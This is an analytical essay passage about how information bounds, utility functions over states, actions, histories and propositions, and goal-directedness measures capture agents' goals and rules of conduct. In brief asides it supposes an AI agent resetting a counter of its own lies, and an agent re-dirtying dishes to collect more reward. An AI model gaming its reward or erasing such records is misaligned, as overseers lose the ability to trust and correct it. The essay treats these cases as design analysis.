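A result from August 2026 replaces low entropy with closeness to a goal distribution, which can have high entropy. It appears in a post written for Dovetail's research fellowship. The post has not been peer-reviewed, and its author says the language models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol helped significantly with the proofs.

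The agent's loss is the KL divergence between the goal distribution and the distribution of outcomes it produces, averaged over the situations it might face. The loss is the number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes drawn from the goal distribution with a code built for the agent's actual outcomes. If the goal is certain success, the loss in each situation is $-\log_2$ of the probability of success. That is 0 bits for an agent that always succeeds, about 0.014 bits for one that succeeds 99% of the time, 1 bit for one that succeeds half the time, and infinite for one that can't succeed. If the two distributions were swapped, even a 1% chance of failure would make the loss infinite.

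If $L_{\text{blind}}$ is the lowest loss that a blind policy can achieve, the theorem has the form

$$L_{\text{blind}} - L_{\text{agent}} \le I(X;A) + \text{a correction}$$

where the correction disappears if the agent's loss is zero. Unlike in the older theorem, the blind policy has to face the same starting distribution as the agent.

In the post's first example, rain and dry weather are equally likely, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. It succeeds only if it goes out with the umbrella in rain or without it in dry weather. A blind agent that always takes the umbrella never succeeds on dry days, so its loss is infinite. The best blind policy is to toss a coin each day to decide whether to take it, for a loss of 1 bit. An agent that always succeeds must therefore have at least one bit of information about the weather. The theorem also implies that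 an agent that succeeds 99% of the time in each kind of weather must have some information. Calculated directly, the minimum is about 0.92 bits.

In this case, the Touchette–Lloyd theorem does not guarantee that the agent has any information. The weather has 1 bit of entropy, and the result of the trip has about 0.08 bits for the agent that succeeds 99% of the time, so the agent removes about 0.92 bits. But a blind agent that always stays at home removes the full bit, because it is certain to fail, and certain failure has zero entropy, as certain success does. Since $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is at least as large as the entropy the agent removes, the theorem's inequality holds even if the agent has no information.

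When the agent always succeeds, the new bound is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose we shuffle the agent's actions, so that each is as common as before but no longer depends on the weather. In any given weather, the shuffled agent succeeds whenever it picks an action that the original would have taken. Its loss is at most the KL divergence between the original agent's actions in that weather and its actions overall, which averages to the mutual information. The best blind policy does at least as well as the shuffled agent, so its loss can't exceed the mutual information either. The correction for imperfect agents needs several more pages of proof and depends more on the unreviewed work.

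In another example, a service can develop six faults, and the agent has five repairs. Each fault has at least one repair that fixes it. The post computes a lower bound on the information that an agent must have if it always succeeds, using only the frequencies of the faults and what each repair does. This bound is well above the Touchette–Lloyd bound.

Suppose there are six equally likely faults and three repairs, each of which fixes a different pair of faults. The best blind policy picks a repair at random and succeeds a third of the time, for a loss of $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. An agent that always succeeds therefore needs at least that much information, and choosing the right repair takes exactly that much. The older theorem guarantees only that the agent needs at least 0.58 bits. The agent turns 2.58 bits of uncertainty about the fault into certain success, but a blind agent that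 always tries the first repair turns 2 bits into certain failure when only the four faults it can't fix occur, and the theorem subtracts the second figure from the first.

The post also uses poker to show that a goal distribution can have high entropy, but it doesn't calculate a bound for the game. We can calculate one for the simplified game above, where the target is to bet every winning hand and half of the worthless ones. A blind player does best by betting three quarters of the time, with an average loss of about 0.31 bits. This loss equals the mutual information between hand and bet when the player follows the target strategy. The Touchette–Lloyd bound is again trivial, because a player who always checks is perfectly predictable.

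The new theorem therefore covers goals that call for variety, but it requires more information. Applying the older theorem requires knowing how the system responds to actions and how much entropy the agent removes. The new one also requires a goal distribution, so an observer who doesn't yet know what the agent is trying to do can't use it. Its baseline is easier to find, though, because a simple iterative calculation can approximate $L_{\text{blind}}$ as closely as one likes, provided that in each situation, some action can achieve each outcome the goal calls for there.

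### Information without structure

Neither theorem shows that an agent has a world model in Wentworth's sense. A moisture sensor wired to a hook that releases an umbrella could provide the one bit about the weather without any search process.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure a different kind of information, about how the world responds to actions. In an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, an observer initially treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. They prove that learning which policy is optimal for a known reward function gives the observer exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment.

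With eight states and two actions, for instance, there are $2^8 = 256$ policies that pick one action for each state. Relabelling the actions in some states turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore provides 8 bits.

The theorem requires only that the reward function give some state a higher reward than another, so it excludes an agent indifferent to all eight states. An agent that likes seven of the eight states equally and an agent that likes only one both have optimal policies that carry 8 bits. The uniform prior matters because under it, each choice of action affects the reward in almost every environment. An observer learns the 8 bits from being told that the policy is optimal, so the agent doesn't have to store them as a model.

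*General agents need world models*, by Richens, Everitt and Abel, shows that if an agent can generalize across multi-step goals, one can extract a predictive model of its environment from its policy, not just a number of bits. The model has to be more accurate if the agent performs better or handles more complex goals. The argument depends on the agent being competent at many goals, so it doesn't apply to a machine that can only keep one lamp on, however reliably it does so.

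## Goals about conduct and the choice of what utility ranks

The final state may not show whether an agent met a goal about its own conduct, as with the rule against touching switch 17. Suppose a sales agent can get a customer's signature by describing a car honestly or by lying about its mileage, and nobody discovers the lie. If we describe the final state by who has the car and who has the money, both routes end in the same state. A utility function over final states gives that state a single number, so it can't rank the honest route higher. A utility function over histories can give the honest route 1 and the other 0.

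The goal "do the task and then stop" has the same problem. Suppose one robot washes the dishes and then stays still, while another washes them, empties the cupboard and puts everything back. The kitchen ends up the same in both cases, but only the first robot stopped after finishing the task.

Whether a utility function over final states can express a rule against lying depends on how much detail the state includes. A lie to a customer leaves traces in the customer's memory and the agent's logs, and if the laws of physics are reversible, a complete description of the present fixes the past. But a utility function over such descriptions would have to reconstruct the history to rank them. Designers can more easily add a record to the state, such as a counter of lies. This turns the rule into a goal about the final state, but it also gives the agent a reason to reset the counter.

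### Four things utility can rank

A utility function can rank final states, actions, histories or propositions. To rank actions, a designer gives each action a reward that depends on what the agent observes at that moment, then adds up the rewards. A proposition is a claim such as "I tell no lies today", which leaves the rest of the world undescribed.

| Utility ranks | A goal it can express | A goal it can't express |
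|---|---|---|
| Final states | Have the car sold by evening | Don't lie, if lies leave no trace |
| Actions, one step at a time | Tell as few lies as possible | Charge two customers the same price, without a memory |
| Histories | Charge two customers the same price | Be someone who would refuse a bribe, if nobody offers one |
| Propositions | Be someone who would refuse a bribe | Prefer a gamble to both of its possible results |

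The price of the freedom that histories give is that any behaviour at all fits some utility function over them.

### The case for ranking actions

In online discussions of AI safety, some people recommend giving agents preferences over actions. Suppose one trading agent cares only about profit. We can define a second agent that gets utility 1 for doing whatever the first would do in its place, and 0 for anything else. It trades just as well. Now suppose that whenever the first agent would do something illegal, the second instead gets utility 1 for making no trade. The second agent then gives up only illegal profits, and it still maximizes a utility function.

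This design is hard to train because a firm knows its profit every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. It also requires training two agents, and a sufficiently capable first agent might do harm before anyone has copied it. A method called MONA avoids the copying by rewarding an agent for the results of its current step plus an overseer's approval of the action. The agent therefore gains nothing from a plan whose benefits come several steps later unless the overseer approves of each step.

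Designers can also put a rule into the controls instead of the utility function. A chess program that can only submit legal moves doesn't need a preference against cheating.

### What rewards for single steps leave out

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from numerical rewards, the "reward hypothesis" is that we can treat any goal as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. It considers three kinds of task, in which the designer specifies a set of acceptable policies (a policy says what to do in each state), an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories (histories of a fixed length). The orderings can be partial, leaving some pairs unranked. For each kind, the paper identifies tasks that no Markov reward captures.

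One of their examples has two states and two actions, and accepts only the policies that choose a different action in each state. If we swap the names of the actions in one state, it becomes a rule of fairness. Suppose a shop agent serves customers A and B in turn, quotes each a high or a low price, and has no memory. The designer wants both customers to get the same price and doesn't mind which. Since the agent meets both customers whatever it does, the value of a policy is the reward for A's price plus the reward for B's. Therefore

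$$V(\text{high, high}) + V(\text{low, low}) = V(\text{high, low}) + V(\text{low, high})$$

because each side contains the same four rewards. The two fair policies can't both be better than the two unfair ones. Counting later rewards for less changes the weights but not the equality.

A milder rule also fails. Suppose the designer forbids charging both customers the high price but accepts the other three policies. For the forbidden policy to come last, the high price must earn less reward than the low one with each customer. Charging both the low price is then the single best policy, so the agent will always choose it, even though the designer would also accept two others. Abel and colleagues use the same pattern to show that in some cases a reward can place all the acceptable policies above the rest but cannot make them equally good.

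Their algorithm finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, in polynomial time. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward function works in both.

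If the agent can remember the last price it quoted, the designer can solve the shop's problem by rewarding it for quoting that price again.

### When a reward for single steps is enough

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences over histories and lotteries over them. If these preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, a utility function *u* over histories represents them. We can then define the reward for each step as the change it makes to *u*, so that the rewards add up to *u*. But computing such a reward can require remembering the whole history.

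For a reward that depends only on the current step, they prove that a fifth condition is necessary and sufficient. Each type of step *t* must have a number γ(*t*) between 0 and 1, such that putting *t* in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(*t*). Utility then has the form

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the history *h* with the step *t* put before it, and *r*(*t*) is the reward for that step. The multiplier can weaken a preference or erase it, but it can't reverse one. The shop's rule fails because it requires a reversal. After a high price for A, a high price for B is better, and after a low price it is worse.

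The goal "never lie" meets the condition, even if the agent considers one lie as bad as ten. A lie has a reward of −1 and a multiplier of 0, and every other step has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. Utility is then 0 for an honest history and −1 for any other. A drawback of the multiplier of 0 is that an agent that has lied once has no further reason to be honest.

"Do the task and then stop" requires a preference reversal if the agent can't tell whether the task is done, because it should act before the task is done but not afterwards. If the agent can see that the dishes are clean, a reward of 1 for finishing and −2 for any later action is enough. With a penalty of only 1, the agent could dirty the dishes and wash them again without losing any reward overall.

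### Goals that histories can't express

In another example from Abel and colleagues, a policy never reaches one of the states. The designer still cares what the agent would do there, just as an employer might want someone who would refuse a bribe even if nobody ever offers one. Two agents that differ only in what they would do in that state produce the same histories, so no utility function over histories can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues accept this consequence because they assume preferences between policies depend only on the histories the policies produce.

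Limits on averages don't fit either. Suppose the sales agent should make as many deals as possible while lying at most once a week on average. An honest week brings one deal, and a week with two lies brings three. The honest week is better because the other breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent works each week or takes it off. Working honestly then averages half a deal a week. Lying averages one and a half deals and one lie, which is within the limit, so lying is better. Mixing both options with the same week off has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and another that violates continuity.

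An absolute ban on lying also violates continuity if the agent wants anything else. If no number of deals can justify even a tiny chance of a lie, no gamble between an honest deal and a lie is as good as an honest day without a deal. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes such a ban as giving one's own lies infinite disvalue, but a utility function can only use finite numbers. If a deal is worth 1 and a lie −1,000,000, the agent will accept a deal when the risk of a later lie is below about one in a million.

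One response is to use rewards with several components. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), such rewards can capture any set of deterministic policies. In the shop, for instance, one total could record A's prices minus B's and another B's minus A's, and a policy would be acceptable if neither total were negative. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra expressive power requires giving up at least one of the axioms.

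Completeness may also be too strong an assumption. An agent might prefer neither justice to mercy nor mercy to justice, yet not be indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values.

### Ranking propositions

Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a version of decision theory in which an agent assigns utilities to propositions directly. The main requirement is that the utilities average correctly. If *E* can come true in two mutually exclusive ways, *A* and *B*, then

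$$U(E) = P(A\mid E)\,U(A) + P(B\mid E)\,U(B)$$

Suppose a customer's signature is worth 1 if the agent was honest and −9 if it lied. If the agent thinks a signature would be obtained honestly with probability 0.9, then "the customer signs" is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0. The calculation doesn't need a complete description of the world.

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski uses this theory to argue against the view that utility must be a computable function of complete physical worlds. On that view, a utility function that penalizes lies has to compute from a description of particles whether a lie occurred. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the proposition "I lied" can have its own utility, and so can "I would refuse a bribe" if the agent has propositions about its own dispositions.

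Demski's main example is a button that the agent may press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10 regardless of the day, and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can compute this utility from an infinite record of days, because if the agent never presses the button, the program searches forever. An agent that assigns probabilities to propositions doesn't need to search the record. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at first, about −3.3 after one day without a press, and −6 after two. Demski notes that such an agent would press the button immediately.

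The goal "do the task and then stop forever" has a similar structure. A finite record can show that the agent started again, but never that it stopped for good. A deadline removes this problem because a finite record can then cover the whole period in which the agent must stay stopped.

A reviewer of Demski's post agreed that agents should have preferences about things like human welfare instead of quantum fields, but thought the theory gave only a hint of how this would work. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how the agent revises their utilities as it learns. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. The first criticism is serious for conduct goals, because an agent that ranks "I lied" still needs a way to tell when the proposition is true.

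The averaging rule also excludes some goals. The agent with the weekly limit prefers the coin toss between a week off and a lying week to the certainty of either, but an average cannot be higher than both of the values it averages. Representing this preference would require further propositions about the agent's own policy.

### Restating rules as rankings of outcomes

Moral philosophers have a parallel debate about whether a rule such as "keep your promises" amounts to a ranking of outcomes. According to act-consequentialism, an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. To "consequentialize" another moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. James Dreier's method is to count whatever the theory treats as morally relevant as part of the outcome, so that a broken promise is itself a bad consequence.

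Ranking outcomes only by how many promises are broken isn't enough to capture goals about conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who could break his promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Two broken promises seem worse than one, yet most people think that Abe should keep his. Consequentializers usually answer that Abe's ranking may give special weight to his own promises. A utility function can represent such a ranking because it describes one agent's preferences.

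The harder case involves a single agent at different times. *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz 2020) describes a case in which you have set a runaway trolley going towards five people, and can now reduce your murders from five to one by pushing someone else in front of it. The sales agent could likewise face a choice between telling one lie now and telling five later. If its utility is minus the number of lies, it tells the lie now, although "do not lie" forbids it. Halving the weight of a lie with each step of delay prevents this. A lie now lowers utility by 1, and one lie at each of the next five steps lowers it by 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32, which is just under 1. But a lie ten steps away counts only about a thousandth as much as one now, so the agent has little reason to take precautions against it.

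The recipe does not work for every theory. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) proves that a theory fits a single ranking if and only if it meets three conditions. It must permit the same choices to every agent, it must always permit at least one option, and if it permits *x* but forbids *y* in one situation, it must never permit *y* when *x* is available. Only the last two conditions matter for the utility function of a single agent. A set of absolute prohibitions fails the second of the three conditions if a situation can arise in which every option violates one of them. Maximizing utility always permits at least one option when there are finitely many options, because at least one of them has the highest utility.

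Brown's example for the third condition is a rule that permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one available. If the options have 100, 80 and 120 units, the threshold is 96, so the rule permits the option with 100 and forbids the one with 80. If an option with 60 units replaces the one with 120, the threshold falls to 80 and the rule permits both the 100 and the 80. No single ranking gives both results. The satiable goal of having ten paperclips is different because its threshold doesn't depend on the other options. One could include the menu in the description of the outcome, but Brown replies that many different rankings would then give the same verdicts, so no single one would be "the good" that everyone should maximize, though decision theorists can accept this.

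Muñoz objects that consequentializing undermines the reason for being a consequentialist. He argues that "it can't be wrong to bring about the best outcome" is compelling only if acting is nothing more than producing an outcome. But someone who thinks that killing one person is worse than letting five die, even though killing the one leaves fewer people dead, believes that there is more to acting than its effects. Douglas Portmore, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, holds that every intentional act aims at making the world go a certain way, and that the aim may be just to perform the act, as when someone runs in order to run. Muñoz considers this broad sense of "producing" and concludes that it doesn't help, because the consequentializer still distinguishes acts with the same effects.

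Muñoz seems right about the agent's motivation, but his argument doesn't rule out the representation. Some philosophers restate rules as rankings only to apply decision theory under uncertainty, without claiming that the ranking explains why the acts are wrong. A utility function over histories doesn't need to explain this either. It gives a high number to histories without lies, but the agent may refuse to lie because of what it owes the customer, not to bring about a particular kind of history.

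### Counting histories

For rules of conduct, the compression claim depends heavily on whether we count states or histories. Suppose an agent has four possible actions at each step, and a rule forbids one of them. The rule leaves three quarters of the options, a narrowing of about 0.415 bits, the same as for the agent that likes three quarters of all states. After ten steps, $3^{10}$ = 59,049 of the $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 possible histories follow the rule. That is about 5.6%, a narrowing of 4.15 bits. After a hundred steps the narrowing is 41.5 bits, even though the rule is equally strict at every step. But if the forbidden action leaves no trace, following the rule doesn't narrow the final states at all.

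Choosing the one right option out of sixteen takes 4 bits, about as much as ten easy abstentions. Duties and bans also take very different numbers of bits. About 94% of the histories contain a given action at least once, so a duty to perform it at some point takes only 0.08 bits, while a ban on it takes 4.15. An agent that controls its own actions can easily do either. The most extreme case is an agent that has finished its task and stops. If waiting is one of the four actions, waiting for ten steps is a single history out of about a million, or 20 bits, and each further step adds another 2.

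These figures assume that every action is equally likely by default. If the agent would otherwise have taken the forbidden action only 1% of the time, ten steps of compliance take about 0.15 bits. If a designer has removed that action from the controls, as with the chess program, compliance takes no bits.

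## When ascribing a utility function says something

Utility functions over histories can represent rules of conduct, but they can also represent any other way of behaving. We therefore learn nothing about a system from hearing that it has a utility function, unless we restrict which utility functions count.

### The triviality argument

Rohin Shah illustrates the problem with a robot that only twitches. Hardly anyone would say that it pursues a goal, yet we can show that it maximizes expected utility:

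1. The robot has a policy, a rule that gives its next action for every history so far.
2. A utility function may assign any numbers to complete histories, which include the robot's own actions.
3. We can therefore assign 1 to every history in which the robot always takes the action its policy gives, and 0 to all others.
4. Following the policy earns 1 for certain, and no other policy can earn more.

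The same argument works for any behaviour, not just twitching, so every policy maximizes some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that whatever an agent has been observed to do, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends this to every object in the universe, since each one perfectly maximizes the function that assigns 1 to its actual effects and 0 to any others.

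The function has to assign a value to the history as a whole. Suppose the policy tells the robot to switch itself off at the third step, but to go on twitching if it is still running after that. If we gave the robot 1 point for each step that follows the policy, it would score 3 by obeying. By staying on at the third step, it would lose one point but could gain many more later. If the twitches come from a random number generator, we can give 1 to every history the generator could produce. The robot still maximizes this function, but so does a robot whose generator produces one twitch more often than the others, so the function doesn't help us predict which twitches are common.

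The argument is compatible with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that consistent preferences have a utility function, since the argument only involves choosing preferences to fit the behaviour. Agents may still tend to become goal-directed for other reasons. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that coherence pushes them that way. Training that scores a system on later results may do so too, but that doesn't follow from the axioms.

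### Finer outcomes, weaker constraints

The argument depends on describing outcomes in fine detail. A reader of *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, an essay on when purposes describe behaviour better than procedures do, proposed an agent that moves from state A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. If each move shows a preference, the preferences are circular, so no utility function over the three states fits them. The essay's author replied that a utility function over histories can assign higher utility to those in which B follows A, C follows B and A follows C.

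Choices between gambles work the same way. In a paradox due to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function over amounts of money fits both choices. The first requires

$$0.11\,u(1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(5\text{m}) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

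and the second requires the opposite. But if the offers come on different days and the utility of money may depend on the day, the two inequalities are about different numbers and no longer conflict. One extra variable of this kind is enough to excuse any set of choices made at different times.

A class of utility functions therefore constrains an agent only if every function in the class assigns some available actions lower expected utility than others. Restricting the class to functions of the state, with no record of actions, rules out the construction above but still allows the constant function, under which every action is equally good. If the robot's twitches affect nothing outside its body, the robot also trivially maximizes every function of the outside world.

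Requiring a utility function to rank only a small set of histories best doesn't exclude the trivial function. The requirement is motivated by one obvious difference between a builder and a twitching robot, which both maximize something. The builder turns many possible arrangements of timber into a few. But if the robot chooses among four twitches at each of 100 steps, its function ranks only one of $4^{100}$ histories best, so the robot meets the requirement. A railway signaller who wants only to avoid a crash doesn't. The robot's function is trivial because it was chosen after seeing the behaviour, so we need to restrict that choice.

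### Small target sets and simple functions

Flint avoids the problem by defining optimization without utility functions. Under his definition, an optimizing system reaches a small target set despite disturbances. He told a reader that he preferred a set to a preference ordering because one can always invent an ordering that makes a system look like an optimizer. The reader answered that one can also declare wherever the system ended up to be its target. Flint replied that most systems go off in a different direction when disturbed and don't correct themselves.

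The reader then suggested that requiring a small target set serves the same purpose as requiring a simple utility function. Flint disagreed, because the simplest utility function is a constant, and a system that maximizes a constant can wander anywhere. He thought the utility function should instead have a peak surrounded by a large basin that contains the starting state. This answers the triviality argument well, since a twitching robot corrects nothing outside itself. But it excludes agents whose goals are satisfied in most states, and it includes a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley.

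*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* has a different answer to the problem of the constant function. It compares two ways of describing an agent. The first is the shortest program that produces its behaviour from its inputs and memory. The second is the shortest program for a utility function that the behaviour maximizes, plus the number of bits needed to pick out this behaviour from all the others that maximize the same function. An agent's "telos" is the number of bits saved by the second description:

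$$\text{telos} = (\text{behaviour} + C) - (\text{utility function} + \text{picking out the behaviour})$$

where each term is a length in bits and *C* is the fixed cost of turning a behaviour into a function that rewards it.

Suppose the robot follows a patternless list of 100 twitches, each of four possible kinds. The list takes about 200 bits to describe. A function that rewards exactly this list also takes about 200 bits. A constant function takes almost none, but picking out the list then takes another 200. Neither function saves any bits beyond the fixed overhead. According to the essay, an AI system that maximizes paperclips would have an enormous telos, because its goal is simple but its responses to obstacles are complicated. A pocket calculator would have almost none, and people would fall somewhere in between.

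The paperclip example has a serious problem. Orseau, McGill and Legg (*Agents and Devices*, 2018) point out that if we ignore computing time, a short program can contain a goal and a general method for pursuing it. The shortest program for the behaviour is then longer than the goal by only about the length of that method, however complicated the behaviour looks. The gap can be large if we also penalise computing time, but the result then depends on how heavily we penalise it.

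### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks whether thinking of a system as having beliefs and desires helps us predict it. He calls this way of thinking the "intentional stance", in contrast to the "physical stance" of working from physical laws. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* relies on a similar idea. Every object maximizes something, but a system's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to you, if you find it useful to model the system as a maximizer.

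Orseau and colleagues discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newtonian physics is more useful. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of a Go program is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

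They turn this into a calculation. A device maps inputs to outputs, while an agent chooses the best action for some goal, apart from occasional errors. They start with even odds and use Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability of the behaviour over all the agents considered, and $M_d$ is the same average for devices. They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were to reach one of the balloons, and a device could react only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. The table shows $-\ln M_d$ and $-\ln M_g$, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

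| Movement | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route is more strongly classified as an agent's than the direct route is, because the balloon was hard to reach and the longer path gave more evidence.

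The results depend on which goals and devices the observer considers. "Avoid walls" wasn't on the list of goals, so the triangle that followed the walls couldn't count as an agent with that goal. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It looked like a device at first, but overwhelmingly like an agent once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals. Modelling the random movement as rolls of a fair four-sided die would score 138.6, better than describing it as an agent or a device. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge.

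### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a device. They ask how much better we predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a utility function *U* and a policy π, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

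$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi^*(D\mid \text{what the agent observes}) - \log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here *D* runs over the agent's decisions, and $n_D$ is the number of options in decision *D*. The maximum is over models π\* of an agent pursuing *U*, one for each possible level of success. Each model is as random as it can be while achieving that level, which avoids assumptions the goal doesn't justify.

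In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The possible models are mice that move towards the cheese with some fixed probability, and the best model of this mouse uses 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is

$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

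For a coin toss, the figure is $\ln\tfrac12 \approx -0.69$, so MEG is 0.19 in natural logarithms, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 (one bit), and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores one bit, because always avoiding it is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

Doubling the utilities doesn't change MEG, because MEG already takes the maximum over every level of success. But we could make the number of bits saved under Wentworth's code anything we liked by changing α.

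MEG falls as a goal becomes easier. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues had agents cross a windy grid to a goal region while avoiding a cliff. As the region grew from one square to four, MEG for the true goal fell, because more policies did well and success was weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. But MEG stayed high for the utility function that best predicted the agents' behaviour, because they always went to the nearest part of the region, as if they wanted only those squares. This is a serious source of error for agents with easily satisfied goals. If an agent would be happy with any of three lamp colours but always chooses blue, it scores 0.415 bits for its actual goal and 2 bits for wanting blue, so a search for the utility function that predicts it best would give it a narrower goal than it has.

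Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise several objections to MEG. They consider an agent searching at random for cheese in a maze that has none, a "cheese-craving" stone that can't move, and a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. They argue that these cases blur the line between having a goal and being able to achieve it, and that the verdict on the black hole depends on how we model the situation. But MEG is zero in all three cases, because no action does better than any other. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score means a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not necessarily a lack of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a method from Everitt and colleagues that first measures what a system can do and then measures how fully it uses that ability.

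Rajcic and Søgaard's point about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and we can't tell which by watching it in one maze. The problem gets harder if two mice compete for the cheese, because each one's best move then depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because any such measure only shows how well a formal model fits a system. That conclusion is compatible with the approaches of Dennett and of Orseau and colleagues, which already treat the question as relative to an observer.

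### Five agents

We can compare the restrictions on five agents that each make 100 choices among four options.

- The indifferent agent presses four buttons at random, 25 times each. Each button gives a lamp a different colour.
- The agent that likes three quarters of all states has the same buttons. It never chooses red, and chooses about equally often among the other colours.
- The thermostat is a crude one that faces four equally common disturbances. It always picks the one setting that brings the room back to 20 °C.
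- The rule-follower is a sales agent with four scripts that all lead to the same sale. One contains a lie, so it picks at random among the other three.
- The twitching robot follows a patternless list in which each of four twitches occurs 25 times. The twitches don't affect anything else.

The test of agents against devices uses the formulas of Orseau and colleagues with four possible goals, one for each option or, for the thermostat, one for each of four temperatures. MEG is given in bits per choice for the highest-scoring goal.

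| Agent | Small target set of states? | Goal shorter than behaviour? | Odds of agent over device | MEG over outcomes | MEG over own choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | No | No | 19 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Likes three quarters | Three of four states | No | 3.6 to 1 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| Thermostat | Yes | Barely | 3 × 10^11 to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rule-follower | No | No | 3.6 to 1 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Twitching robot | No | No | 19 to 1 | 0 | 2 |

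Only the thermostat does well on every measure, and it barely passes the test of simplicity. Stating the goals barely shortens the descriptions of these agents, because in such plain situations their behaviour is also simple or has no pattern at all. If a robot had to keep a lamp from turning red in a house full of children and faulty wiring, its behaviour could be complicated while its goal stayed simple and broad. A goal can therefore shorten an agent's description without having a small target set.

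The odds in the fourth column are a reason for caution about the method, because they make the indifferent agent look more like an agent than the one that really avoids red. This happens because the goal model has only one adjustable number, the error rate, while the device model has three adjustable frequencies and is penalized for them. On the grid with balloons, random movement was classified as a device. The thermostat's odds are also huge because it is compared with a device that has to learn its response to each disturbance separately. Against a device that follows the rule "do the opposite of the disturbance", the odds would be close to even, which is where Dennett puts thermostats.

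MEG over outcomes gives the most sensible results for the first three agents. It also gives the agent that likes three quarters of all states a small positive score, 0.415 bits, rather than a yes-or-no answer on whether it has a goal. That score equals the narrowing in localdeity's example because the agent here picks at random among the states it likes.

The rule-follower is the hardest of the five for these tests. All its scripts lead to the same sale, so we can detect the rule only by measuring the agent's choices as well as the outcomes. But if we do that, the twitching robot scores higher than the rule-follower. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if we measure goal-directedness towards the agent's own actions and allow flexible enough utility functions.

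The two differ in whether they predict behaviour in a new situation. If we give the sales agent four new scripts, "it avoids lies" predicts which one it won't use, but a function fitted to the robot's first hundred twitches doesn't predict the next one. The reader who proposed the agent that goes round in circles made a similar point, that a utility function fitted only to an agent's past behaviour is useless for prediction. MacDermott and colleagues also suggest that true goals may predict behaviour when circumstances change, while accidental ones fail.

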